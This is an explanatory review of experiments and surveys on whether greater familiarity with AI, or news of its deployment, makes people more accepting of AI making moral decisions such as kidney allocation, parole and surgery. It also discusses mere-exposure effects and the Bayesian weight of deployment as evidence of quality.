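The reversal also can't rule out a small effect of familiarity alongside a larger effect of merit. To isolate familiarity, the experiment needed a group who read that no exchange uses computers yet and that success data are lacking, but it didn't include one. If that group had moved more than 0.29 points towards humans, it would have shown that the news of current use had some effect of its own.

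### How much weight the study can bear

The most serious problem is that everyone in the two article experiments read an article about kidney exchange that mentioned computers. No comparison group read an article that left computers out or answered the questions twice with no article in between. The 0.49-point change therefore combines the effect of the information with any effect of answering the same question twice within a few minutes.

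Some participants may change their answers to please the researchers. Someone who says they aren't sure who should run a kidney exchange, reads a page about computers running one, and immediately gets the same question again can easily guess which answer the researchers want. Uncertain people are probably the most willing to give that answer, and the researchers picked this scenario because people were uncertain about it.

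The researchers had predicted that an article about kidneys wouldn't affect non-medical decisions, but preferences about who should investigate bribery also moved towards computers, by about 0.2 points in each experiment. This suggests that some of the shift on kidney exchange was general drift. Drift probably doesn't explain all of it, because the kidney shift was more than twice as large and preferences in most of the other scenarios barely changed.

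The bribery result may be partly due to chance. Six scenarios and four versions of the article make 24 possible tests in each experiment. About one of these should come out significant by chance, and the paper mentions no correction for this. The version that seemed to drive the shift on bribery was the one about success in the first experiment but the bare article in the second, which is too inconsistent to be worth explaining.

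The third experiment is stronger in one respect, because its key comparison is between two groups that both answered repeated questions, so compliance should have affected them about equally. The difference between them was also large (p < 0.001) and would remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the lack of success data cancelled the benefit of current use. The evidence that it did more than that, and left the second group leaning more towards humans than at the start, is weaker (p = 0.033). The overall ranking of success above current use is also less certain than it looks, because each participant saw all the hypotheticals and may have felt that they ought to rank them.

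The size of the shifts is also unclear. The paper describes a seven-point scale for the surveys and says the article experiments asked about preferences in the same way, but it reports the shifts on a five-point scale. A shift of 0.49 is about 12% of the distance from one end to the other on a five-point scale, and about 8% on a seven-point scale. Either way, the average participant moved from being unsure to leaning slightly towards computers.

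Participants in these experiments did not choose who would handle their own transplant or a relative's, and the researchers did not question them again a week later. Kramer and colleagues call their results preliminary and exploratory. They also tested the article on a decision about which most people had no firm view. Someone who is sure that a judge should decide on parole might not change their mind after reading that some courts use software.

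### Experiments since 2018

Several later experiments change what people know about AI or about who uses it, then measure their reactions. None repeats the kidney article or the contrast between use with and without success data. Together they support the broad finding that such information can shift people's reactions, but their results differ on how much other people's use of AI matters.

In the study closest in spirit to this question, *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) gave 594 US residents a story about a state commission reviewing how colleges choose their students. In one version, the college has employed a human admissions officer for ten years, about 85% of colleges do the same, and colleges across the state depend on such officers. In the other, the college has used an algorithm for ten years, and about 85%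 of colleges use one. The commission then tests either the officer or the algorithm by mixing the applications of 30 students who failed to graduate into a pile of 100. Whichever it tests misses 16 of the 30.

Participants then chose which method the state should use for the next five years. Tariq and colleagues report how many people stuck with the method that had failed the test. Since there were only two options, their figures also give the share who chose the algorithm:

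| Usual method in the story | After the officer failed the test | After the algorithm failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Human officers | 45% | 11% |
| Algorithms | 82% | 19% |

Making algorithms the usual method raised support for them by 37 percentage points when the officer had failed, but by only 8 when the algorithm had failed. As in the reversal in the kidney experiment, wide use was much more persuasive when people had seen nothing against the algorithm. In Tariq and colleagues' table of results, the choice depended more on who had failed than on which method was usual, although they suggest that being the convention could persuade people more than objective performance does. Among people who read that algorithms were the usual method, support was 82% when the officer had failed and 19% when the algorithm had.

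The second experiment, with 605 people, replaced students with loudspeakers, and either a human or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty ones. Wide use still raised support for an algorithm that had failed, from 6% to 31%. People may be more willing to follow common practice when the worst outcome is a faulty loudspeaker, but this is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in other ways, including a lower error rate.

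Neither experiment isolates familiarity. A method that 85% of colleges have adopted sounds like one that works, and the story also implied that replacing it would be expensive. Tariq and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Their story makes the usual method seem far more common than the kidney article does with its remark that "some exchanges" use computers, which may be why the effect in their experiment was so large.

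Alexander, Blinder and Zak (2018), in *Why trust an algorithm?*, studied a task that involved no moral decision. Participants solved mazes against the clock for money and could spend their own money on help from an algorithm they knew to be imperfect. Telling them that others had used the algorithm increased uptake more than telling them how accurate it was. The third kidney experiment found the opposite, but the tasks are very different. Someone stuck in a maze mainly wants to know whether the help is worth its price, and the fact that others paid for it is a reasonable clue. The kidney experiment also described success as a comparison with humans, which is easier to judge than an accuracy figure by itself.

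Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, studied how much people regret using AI when the result is bad. Their 245 British participants imagined joining a consulting firm where their colleagues or their boss usually asked either an AI tool or a senior analyst for help. In the story, they then used one of the two, and the client disliked the report. When the analyst was the usual source of help, people who had used the AI regretted it 1.14 points more, on a five-point scale, than people who had asked the analyst. When the AI was the usual source, the gap was 0.62 points. Whether the example came from colleagues or the boss made no detectable difference.

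The extra regret about using AI was roughly half as large when using it was common practice. Kornowicz and colleagues contrast this with Bogard and Shu (2022), who found in medical and sports settings that people regretted using an algorithm less than using a human when the algorithm was the norm. Both findings suggest that people are more comfortable using AI when those around them use it. But advice on a market report is not a moral decision, and regret after a failure is only indirect evidence of what someone would choose beforehand.

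Other experiments vary what people learn about AI but not how widespread it looks. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, used a four-way design like the kidney article's, but with information about merit only. People in nationally representative samples from six countries considered ten decisions, most involving serious risks. Each person read briefly about the human's expertise, the data behind the algorithm, both, or neither. In every country a strong majority preferred the human.

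People also trust advances in AI less than other scientific advances. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, had 1,491 US adults read three short excerpts about advances in medicine, language and dating. One group read about advances in AI, such as an algorithm that detects cervical cancer from images, and the other read about scientific advances without AI, such as a new treatment for ovarian cancer. Trust in the AI advances was lower by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating, where the AI excerpt was about romantic relationships with chatbots.

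This doesn't contradict the kidney experiments. Nikolova and Angrisani had no group that read nothing, so an article about AI could have raised trust in AI and still left it below trust in a cancer drug. But the results show that the size of the gap in trust depends heavily on which use of AI people read about. In medicine, differences in excitement and perceived benefit to humanity accounted for most of the gap, while differences in how well people felt they understood the advance accounted for almost none.

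Support for AI in moral decisions rose most in an experiment that gave people much more than an article to read. In 2022, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues held what they call a deliberative poll in Norway, reported in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (2024). Participants read information material, discussed it in small groups and questioned a panel of experts. They considered whether the authorities should use AI in deciding where refugees settle, which prisoners get parole, and which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work.

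The supplementary material, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), compares 118 participants with a control group of 89. On a seven-point scale, support rose 0.85 to 1 point more among participants than in the control group, depending on the decision. Participants' average support for using AI in parole decisions rose from 3.6, leaning toward opposition, to 4.5, leaning toward support. In the control group it stayed at about 3.5.

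Compared with the kidney experiments, this one has a control group and a sample that began with a random draw from the population. But the researchers ended up with only 207 of the 24,001 people they drew, and 61% of those participants had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn. Reweighting the results by age, gender and county gave essentially the same answer, but those weights don't correct for education or for willingness to spend a day discussing AI.

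The Norwegian result is also hard to attribute to familiarity. Participants said they knew more about AI afterwards, but they had also heard arguments, other people's opinions and experts' answers, any of which could have changed their view of how well AI would decide. The questions about refugees and parole asked whether the authorities should be "opening up" to AI, which describes a proposal rather than an established practice. Participants could therefore have become more supportive without believing that Norway already used AI for these decisions.

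## Do people with more experience of AI accept its moral decisions more?

One article, or even a whole day of discussion, is little exposure compared with years of using AI at home and at work. Researchers can cover those years by surveying people about how familiar they are with AI and what they would let it do. But nobody assigned that familiarity at random, and people who are more familiar with AI accept its decisions more in some surveys, less in others, and about equally in still others. Much of this variation comes from what researchers counted as familiarity and which decisions they asked about.

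### Using AI and knowing about it

In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) surveyed two representative samples of 1,000 US adults, in 2018 and 2020, about self-driving vehicles, autonomous surgery, autonomous weapons and automated cyber defence. For surgery, people imagined that autonomous systems could operate on patients "with little to no input from humans" and rated their support on a four-point scale. These uses are less clearly moral decisions than choosing who gets a kidney, but mistakes by a surgical system or a vehicle can kill people, and the weapons in the survey would select their own targets.

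The 2020 survey scored each person's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5. People got one point for using AI at home, one for using it at work and one for letting it choose music or films. They got up to two more for answering factual questions about AI correctly. Sixty-five percent of people scored 0 or 1, and only three people scored 5.

People with higher familiarity scores were more supportive of autonomous vehicles, surgery and cyber defence, but not of weapons. The paper describes going from low to high familiarity as a 9% increase in support for vehicles and a 10% increase for surgery. Those percentages match its regression coefficients of 0.093 and 0.100, which measure the change in support, on the four-point scale, for each extra point of familiarity. Someone with the top score would therefore be about half a point more supportive than someone with a score of 0. That is close to the 0.42-point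 gap between men and women on autonomous vehicles.

The combined score hides a difference between using AI and knowing about it. When Horowitz and colleagues put each part of the score into the analysis separately, they got these changes in support:

| Part of the score | Vehicles | Surgery | Weapons | Cyber defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI at home or at work | +0.16* | +0.20* | +0.09 | +0.08 |
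| Using AI to choose music or films | +0.20* | +0.20* | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Tested knowledge of AI | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.14* | +0.04 |

An asterisk marks results that are significant at the usual 5% level. People who used AI more were more supportive of its use in vehicles and surgery, but knowledge of AI was almost unrelated to support for either. The researchers suspect that their knowledge questions were too hard. One asked which of four statistical techniques was not an example of "supervised learning", and most people must have guessed. Guesses don't predict opinions, so questions that were too hard would explain why knowledge seemed to matter so little for vehicles and surgery. They would not explain why people who answered correctly were less supportive of AI in weapons. That result could be due to chance, or knowledge could make people warier of some uses of AI.

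A larger project with better tests did find that people who knew less about AI were typically more receptive to it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies, most of which measured what people knew about AI with 17 or 25 questions. Students with lower scores, for example, were more willing to use AI for their assignments, and in another study people with lower scores reported using AI more over the previous six months.

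When the researchers asked 301 people online to predict the result, 64% wrongly predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at the customers who knew most about it.

Tully and colleagues attribute the result to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how AI works may think a program needs a sense of humour to predict which jokes people will find funny, and feel some awe when it succeeds. People who know that the program is matching patterns are less impressed. But for tasks that don't seem to need any human quality, people who knew more about AI were more receptive to it.

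Perceived merit can't explain why less knowledgeable people were keener on AI, because they also rated it as less capable and less ethical, and feared it more. If the proposed explanation is right, it should apply to many moral decisions, since people tend to think these call for compassion and other human qualities. The result for weapons in the American survey fits that prediction, but the results for surgery and vehicles don't, because knowledge made no difference there.

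These findings also show how two surveys of the same people could reach opposite conclusions about familiarity. If people who know less about AI use it more, familiar people will seem more accepting in a survey that measures use and less accepting in one that tests knowledge. A score that combines use and knowledge, like the American one, can make both effects look smaller than they are.

Many surveys simply ask people how much they think they know about AI. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) did this in two pilot studies with 331 and 374 people in the United Kingdom. People who felt they knew more about AI did not expect it to be significantly more moral in either study, though in the first they did expect it to become more intelligent. This could be because using AI mostly teaches people about its abilities, but the second study, which described a specific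 fictional AI, found no link with intelligence either. A weak link with morality remains possible, because the estimates in both studies were slightly positive.

### Experience of the decision itself

Very little of the experience in these surveys is of AI making moral decisions. A person who lets Netflix choose a film, for example, learns almost nothing about how well a machine would perform an operation. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults in February 2026 which type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 1% named something related to medicine or health care. For many people, being familiar with AI now probably means being familiar with chatbots.

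More relevantly, Eriksson and colleagues asked people about their experience with each use of AI they rated. They also asked about experience with AI in general, which had a correlation of 0.22 with acceptance, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in general experience therefore account for about 5% of the differences in acceptance.

Experience of a particular use was somewhat more strongly correlated with accepting it for personal uses, such as letting AI manage one's finances (a typical correlation of 0.34), than for uses by organisations, such as hiring or setting pay (0.21). People choose whether to let AI manage their money, so those who do mostly approve of it. They seldom choose whether an employer or a government office uses AI, yet those with experience of such uses still tended to find them more acceptable.

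Unfortunately, hardly anyone has experience of the decisions that matter most here. The survey scored experience from 1 to 5 and acceptability from 1 to 7:

| Use of AI | Average experience | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criminal sentences without human review | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Performing surgery without a human doctor present | 1.17 | 1.90 |
| Deciding whether to launch conventional bombs or missiles | 1.07 | 1.34 |

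Each person rated only 12 uses, so each use received about 70 ratings. Any correlation for criminal sentencing therefore depends on a handful of people who claimed some experience with AI in sentencing, and they may have misread the question. The pattern is much better established for drafting emails than for sentencing.

Across the whole list, the uses that people had most experience of were also the most acceptable, with correlations of about 0.7. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people take up the uses they find acceptable and then find them more acceptable still. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if people took up the uses they found acceptable and the experience didn't change their views. For example, people may have little experience of AI judges because the public and the courts don't want them.

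The kind of decision may also matter. In the survey by Horowitz and colleagues, people who used AI at home or at work were more supportive of autonomous surgery but not significantly more supportive of autonomous weapons, although both put lives at stake. This may be because surgery is a matter of skill once somebody has decided to operate, while selecting targets for a weapon also requires moral judgment about whom to attack. Experience with AI might raise people's opinion of its skill without improving their opinion of its moral judgment. A survey testing this would have to vary skill and moral judgment separately while holding the stakes constant.

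### Who becomes a user

Using AI could correlate strongly with accepting its decisions even if use changed no one's mind. Acceptance may lead to use (reverse causation), or another trait, such as an interest in gadgets or a general trust in technology companies, could lead to both. Researchers can adjust for traits they have measured, as Horowitz and colleagues did for age, sex, education, party and several others, but not for traits they haven't.

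Their data on ride-sharing apps such as Uber and Lyft show the problem well. They reasoned that a person who uses these apps has already handed the driving to somebody else, so handing it to a machine is a smaller step. The people who had used the apps before the Covid-19 pandemic were indeed more favourable to autonomous vehicles:

| Use of ride-sharing apps | People | Support autonomous vehicles | Would ride in one |
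|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 564 | 42% | 32% |
| A few times a year | 234 | 63% | 50% |
| A few times a month | 89 | 67% | 58% |
| A few times a week | 33 | 64% | 64% |
| Almost every day or more | 13 | 62% | 85% |

But frequent riders were no more supportive than occasional ones, which counts against the idea that being driven around makes people comfortable with delegation. Support jumped between people who never used the apps and people who used them a few times a year, then stayed level. Willingness to ride in an autonomous vehicle did keep rising with use, though the last two rows contain only 46 people in total.

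The regression results raise a bigger doubt, because frequent use of ride-sharing apps predicted support for autonomous surgery and autonomous weapons as well as autonomous vehicles. Each step up in frequency went with 0.19 points more support for vehicles, 0.09 for surgery and 0.15 for weapons. Using a ride-sharing app doesn't give people experience of automated missile strikes, so some of the link must come from the kind of person who uses these apps, even after the adjustments for age, education and other factors. The link was strongest for vehicles, so having delegated the driving may still have a smaller effect.

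Comparing people with and without a driving licence involves less self-selection, but the result was less clear. The 123 people without a licence also rely on others to drive them, but often for reasons unrelated to liking new technology. Their average support for autonomous vehicles was 2.52, against 2.37 among people with a licence, which was not a statistically significant difference. The lack of significance may just reflect the small number of non-drivers. Some of them may also have health problems that affect their view of self-driving cars.

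Experiments that assign people to use AI avoid self-selection, and they suggest that use can change preferences. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, even when they had not chosen the AI initially. This effect might not carry over to moral decisions, because experiencing one would rarely tell people as much about the AI's merit. Someone who has talked to a chatbot about a bad day knows whether it helped, but a patient who loses out in a kidney exchange can't tell from that experience whether the software ranked people well.

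The participants in those experiments chose again immediately after the conversation. To look for lasting change, the researchers designed a month-long study with OpenAI in which people talked to an AI every day. They randomly assigned people to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. A study of the same design could ask participants at the start and the end who should decide on parole or allocate organs. That would directly test whether everyday use of AI makes people more willing to give it moral decisions.

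### What happened in Switzerland as AI spread

Acceptance of AI fell in Switzerland as AI became more common, whereas it should have risen if familiarity makes people more accepting. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed representative samples of the Swiss population before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, with 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. The surveys covered seven decisions, several of which are clearly moral: whether to release a prisoner, stop a patient's therapy, invite someone to a job interview or give someone a loan. The others were making a medical diagnosis, setting an insurance premium and identifying fake news.

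Averaged over the seven decisions, the share of answers calling an AI decision "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. The surveys also asked for the best way to make each decision:

| Best way to decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI, with a human who always checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| Human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Human alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |

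Few people in either year wanted to hand decisions over to AI entirely, and the small decline in that group could be due to chance. The main change was that more people wanted to keep AI out of the decision altogether, even as an adviser. For the most serious decisions, such as releasing prisoners and stopping therapy, about 40% wanted this by 2023. Only about 3% thought AI should be able to stop a patient's therapy without human oversight.

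Meanwhile, the Swiss had become much more familiar with AI, at least by name. By the second survey, 96% had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it, although only 15% used it regularly. The share of Swiss news articles that mention AI tripled over the period that Baumann and colleagues examined. This weighs against the idea that seeing AI spread is enough to make people accept it.

The researchers suspect that the coverage caused the fall in acceptance, because much of it was about bias and about chatbots making things up. They didn't analyse what the articles said, so this remains a guess. If they are right, the Swiss heard more about AI and formed a lower opinion of its merit, much as participants in the kidney experiments turned away from computers when they learned that nobody had shown them to be better. People may also have had a different kind of AI in mind in 2023. Both surveys defined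 AI with examples such as Alexa, self-driving cars and facial recognition, but someone who had just seen ChatGPT invent a fact might well have thought of ChatGPT instead.

Acceptance stayed fairly stable among people with university degrees but fell among people with less education. Among women it fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, and among men only for the decision about loans. The surveys can't show whether acceptance also fell among people who used AI, because the second one dropped the first's questions about understanding AI. The remaining measure of digital skills is based on how well people know terms such as "spyware" and "phishing", and it didn't significantly predict acceptance in either year.

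### Why a falling average can hide a positive effect

The Swiss decline and the positive correlations in the United States may look contradictory, but both could be true of the same country. These invented figures show how:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who use AI | 20% | 50% |
| Users who accept its decisions | 60% | 50% |
| Non-users who accept its decisions | 40% | 30% |
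| Everyone who accepts its decisions | 44% | 40% |

Users are more accepting than non-users both times, and the number of users more than doubles, yet overall acceptance falls.

Two very different patterns of change in individuals could produce the same figures. In the first, bad publicity makes everyone 10 points less accepting, but taking up AI makes a new user 20 points more accepting. Familiarity has a large effect in this case, and without it overall acceptance would have dropped to 34%. In the second, using AI changes nobody's mind. A few people turn against AI because of the bad publicity, and the new users come mainly from the non-users who were already most accepting.

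To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they started using AI. Baumann and colleagues questioned different people each time, so their surveys can show that Swiss opinion changed, but not who changed their minds or why. An increase of six percentage points in total rejection could mean that six people in a hundred changed their minds, or that 20 became more hostile while 14 became less so. The Norwegian deliberative poll questioned the same people twice, but in between they had a day of arguments and expert answers, which is very different from using AI.

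Even following the same people over time wouldn't completely settle whether experience with AI changes their opinions. Someone might start using AI because of a new job, and the job might change their opinions in other ways. Random assignment, as in the study with OpenAI, is valuable because it guards against this problem.

### American opinion up to 2026

Americans also became more wary of AI around the launch of ChatGPT. In Pew polls reported in Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and about half in 2023. Pew Research Center also found that the share who had heard or read a lot about AI rose at nearly the same time, from 26% in December 2022 to 33% the following summer.

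The share of people who were concerned then stayed at about half in 2024 and 2025, while more and more people used AI. It should have kept rising if each increase in exposure made people more worried, and fallen if exposure reassured them. A single shift in 2023, when AI suddenly became a public issue, fits the figures better than either explanation. But users could also have become calmer while other people became more worried, leaving the overall share unchanged.

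However, general concern about AI is a poor guide to what people think of particular decisions. In the 2025 poll, 74% of people wanted AI to play a role in weather forecasting and 70% in detecting financial crime, but 60% opposed any role for it in deciding how to govern the country.

By 2026 there was still little sign that Americans were becoming more willing to trust AI with moral decisions. In a survey of 1,099 adult citizens that ended on April 2, YouGov (2026) found that 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it not much or not at all. A somewhat larger share, 32%, trusted it to make unbiased decisions. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that more adults expected AI's effect on them and on society to be negative than positive, and that majorities thought it was advancing too quickly.

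The most useful recent figures come from Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which covers both AI use and specific moral decisions. The share of US adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72%. But fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or who gets priority for a medical procedure. Even if nobody had been willing in 2024, willingness would have risen by less than 10 points, while use rose by 22.

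The same survey shows that frequent use can have had only a limited effect. Some 27% of Americans now use AI every day, and less than 10% would let it decide on parole unsupervised. Even if everyone in the second group were a daily user, more than 60% of daily users would still be unwilling to let AI make that decision alone.

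## Is familiarity a bias or a piece of evidence?

Greater familiarity with AI is associated with greater acceptance in some surveys and experiments, but not all. Whether that link is worrying depends on how exposure changes people's minds. People may simply get used to an idea, or they may take a system's use as a sign that it works. In the second case, they are using familiarity as indirect evidence of merit, so it matters how reliable that evidence is.

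### Liking what one has seen before

Psychologists have long known that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, which is called the mere-exposure effect. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, tested it on 72 people with made-up "Turkish" words. Each person saw and pronounced some words once and others up to 25 times. The frequent words differed from person to person, so that how nice a word sounded would not skew the results. Zajonc then told people the words were adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad each one's meaning was, from 0 to 6. Words they had never seen averaged 2.56, and words they had seen 25 times averaged 3.61. For Chinese-like characters, which people only looked at for two seconds at a time, the average rose from 2.67 to 3.78. When people rated how much they might like men in yearbook photographs, it rose from 2.79 to 3.61.

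A rise of about one point is large for exposure that carries no information. But liking grew with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each of the first few exposures raised it much more than a later one did.

Later studies have also found limits to the effect of repetition on liking. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments) in which the effect was moderate when people saw many different items mixed together and not significant when they saw one item by itself. They think people like frequent items better because those items stand out from rarer ones. In one of their experiments, items shown nine times were better liked when the other items had been shown fewer times, but the number of showings itself had no significant effect. The effect may not be reliable for faces. Young (2022), in *Study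 challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often*, describes four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues, with 100 people in each, in which repetition didn't increase liking.

If the mere exposure effect depends on relative exposure, it should mostly favour humans in moral decisions, because people have heard of far more judges and doctors than sentencing or transplant programs. That would fit the surveys by Kramer and colleagues, where familiarity with humans doing a task predicted preferences more consistently than familiarity with computers doing it.

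People's starting attitude matters too. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues, 2015), repetition made neutral and mildly pleasant smells more pleasant but had no effect on unpleasant ones. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013), people repeatedly saw paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected artist, and by Thomas Kinkade, whose work critics despise. Exposure reduced people's liking for the Kinkades but not for the Millais paintings. So even the effect of mere exposure may depend on merit when people can see the quality for themselves, as they can with a painting but not with a program that ranks kidney patients.

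Most people start out opposed to machines that end life support or decide on parole, so mere exposure probably won't make them much more accepting of those uses. It is more likely to increase acceptance of machines in kidney exchange, on which most people have no firm view.

It is still a big step from liking a word to choosing who should make a decision. The nearest test is about politicians. In *Headlines win elections* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023), online participants clicked through 40 pages of an invented newspaper to follow share prices for a bonus. The headlines, which they didn't need to read, mentioned a politician called Smith or one called Jones, and one of the two names dominated. Participants then voted for a leader of the imaginary country:

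| Headlines | Votes for the frequent name |
|---|---|
| Neutral to slightly positive | 82% |
| Decidedly negative | 42% |
| Evenly balanced | 63% |
| Evenly balanced, other name never mentioned | 69% |

The 42% doesn't differ significantly from an even split. In the two balanced experiments, people also rated the frequent name as more active and more assertive. So some of the effect may have come from a belief about the candidate's qualities, which is perceived merit based on no information.

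So exposure can affect the choice of a decision-maker, but these voters had only two surnames to go on. Someone choosing between a doctor and a computer already has opinions about both, so exposure should have less effect. News about AI is also seldom neutral, and negative headlines removed the advantage of the more frequent name.

### Other ways exposure could raise acceptance

One explanation of the mere exposure effect is that people find familiar things easier to process and mistake that ease for a good quality. Mrkva and Van Boven note that ease of processing also affects whether people judge a statement to be true or a city to be large. Ease is a decent guide to the size of cities because large cities are mentioned more. It would also be a decent guide to the quality of software if good programs got more coverage than bad ones, but the court software COMPAS became widely known largely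 because ProPublica reported on its errors.

Another possibility is that people prefer whatever arrangement is already in place. In the admissions experiment by Tariq and colleagues, support for algorithms was much higher when the story described them as the usual method. A preference for the status quo doesn't depend directly on merit, and the arrangement it favours can change suddenly. The same patient might oppose the matching software the year before a hospital adopts it and defend it the year after. This preference is partly reasonable, because switching costs money and an old system's faults are at least known, but it protects bad programs as well as good ones.

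People also follow others. They may think others know something they don't, and if the others do, following them is a response to merit. Or they may just not want to stand out. Kornowicz and colleagues found that people regretted a bad result from AI less when their colleagues usually used AI, although the result was no better. A hospital manager who copies other hospitals may also expect less blame if something goes wrong, which is close to responsibility shifting.

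Learning from their own results should make people most responsive to merit, but only if they find out what those results were. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. In the third experiment, the adviser was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all four. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt sure of. Half of the students, chosen at random, learned the correct answer after each conversation.

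These are the shares of students whom the adviser talked out of their correct answer in the fifth conversation:

| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Told the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

Students relied much more on the adviser with the good record when they received feedback, but the adviser's record made no significant difference when they didn't. In an earlier experiment without feedback, exposure alone did not make the adviser more or less persuasive as the conversations went on.

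This is evidence against the idea that repeated use increases acceptance, but it covers only a few short conversations. The instructions also referred to "an advisor" without identifying it as an AI, and taking advice on physics is very different from delegating a moral decision. The result about feedback is more useful here, because students couldn't tell a perfect record from a very poor one even though the questions had clear answers.

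Even with feedback, people may not weigh errors by their severity. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research in which people quickly lost trust in algorithms after errors, whether minor or serious. A program that makes many trivial mistakes could then lose more support than one that makes a few terrible ones.

### How much should deployment count?

The remaining possibility is that people infer the system's quality from the fact that somebody uses it, which is ordinary reasoning from evidence.

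Suppose there are 200 kidney-matching programs, 100 good and 100 bad. A patient who knows nothing about a particular program should give it a 50% chance of being good. Now suppose hospitals test programs before adopting them, imperfectly, and end up deploying 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. That makes 80 good programs and 30 bad ones in use. If the patient learns that a hospital uses the program, the chance that it is good rises to 80 out of 110, or about 73%. In the notation of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

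P(good | deployed) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.73

The whole effect comes from the difference between 80% and 30%. If hospitals choose on cost alone, and good programs cost the same as bad ones, they deploy both kinds equally often and the news of deployment tells the patient nothing. The same arithmetic covers several other cases:

| What the patient knows or assumes | Chance that the program is good |
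|---|---|
| Nothing about deployment | 50% |
| A hospital uses it, and hospitals select for quality | 73% |
| A hospital uses it, and hospitals select on cost alone | 50% |
| A hospital considered it and turned it down, and hospitals select for quality | 22% |
| Five reports of one deployment, counted as one | 73% |
| Five reports of one deployment, counted as five separate deployments | 99% |

The 99% comes from applying the same update five times. Each report multiplies the odds by 80/30, or about 2.67, so five reports turn even odds into about 135 to 1. That would be correct if five hospitals had each tested the program and decided independently. It is badly wrong if five newspapers wrote about one hospital, and just as wrong if one hospital ran tests and four others copied it.

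*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) warns against counting the same evidence twice, using Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who buys a second copy of a newspaper to check a story he doubts. Many people make the same mistake when the repetition is harder to see.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), participants made estimates from reports that partly repeated each other. A score of 0 meant they allowed fully for the repetition, and 1 meant they treated every report as independent. The median score was 0.68, and 0.65 when the stakes were higher. A patient in the kidney example who made the same error to the same degree would end up about two-thirds of the way from 73% to 99%, at roughly 91%. When Enke and Zimmermann simplified the task, the median score fell to 0.00, so most people can handle repetition once they notice it.

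UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) reports that people who read articles about an invented tax policy were equally convinced whether the agreement between sources was real or just repetition. Real agreement became more convincing than repetition when researchers told people that the agreeing sources had used different data and methods. A journalist could likewise show how much independent support an AI program has by writing that five hospitals use it but only one has tested it.

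Transplant staff can also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's agreement with her as independent confirmation. If a coordinator and the software both rely on the same faulty blood test, they will agree and both be wrong.

The answer also depends on how likely people thought the program was to be good beforehand. Someone who gives it a 10% chance should move to 23% after learning that a careful hospital uses it, which is still clearly too low to accept it. This may partly explain why so few Americans would let AI decide on parole even though most now use it for something.

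Familiarity is therefore evidence of merit only to the extent that the people who deployed the system chose it for its quality. This fits the reversal in the third experiment by Kramer and colleagues.

### Is it a reasonable shortcut?

Few patients can test a matching program, because they would need the code, the records of past exchanges and a good knowledge of statistics. Most things people depend on are similarly hard for them to check. Drivers cross bridges without inspecting them, relying on engineers' checks and on the likelihood that a dangerous bridge would have been closed. On this view, trusting a system because hospitals have used it for years is a sensible way to rely on the judgment of people who know more. Pfister and colleagues mention a similar shortcut, the recognition heuristic, by which voters prefer a name they recognise to one they don't. This shortcut works well when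 good options become better known than bad ones.

But the shortcut depends on someone finding out how the system performs. When a bridge fails, people can see it, but a bad moral decision often gives no such sign. If a court follows software's advice to keep a man in jail, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime outside. Jones and colleagues similarly point out that feedback on advice in general may come late, may depend on many things besides the advice, and on some questions never comes.

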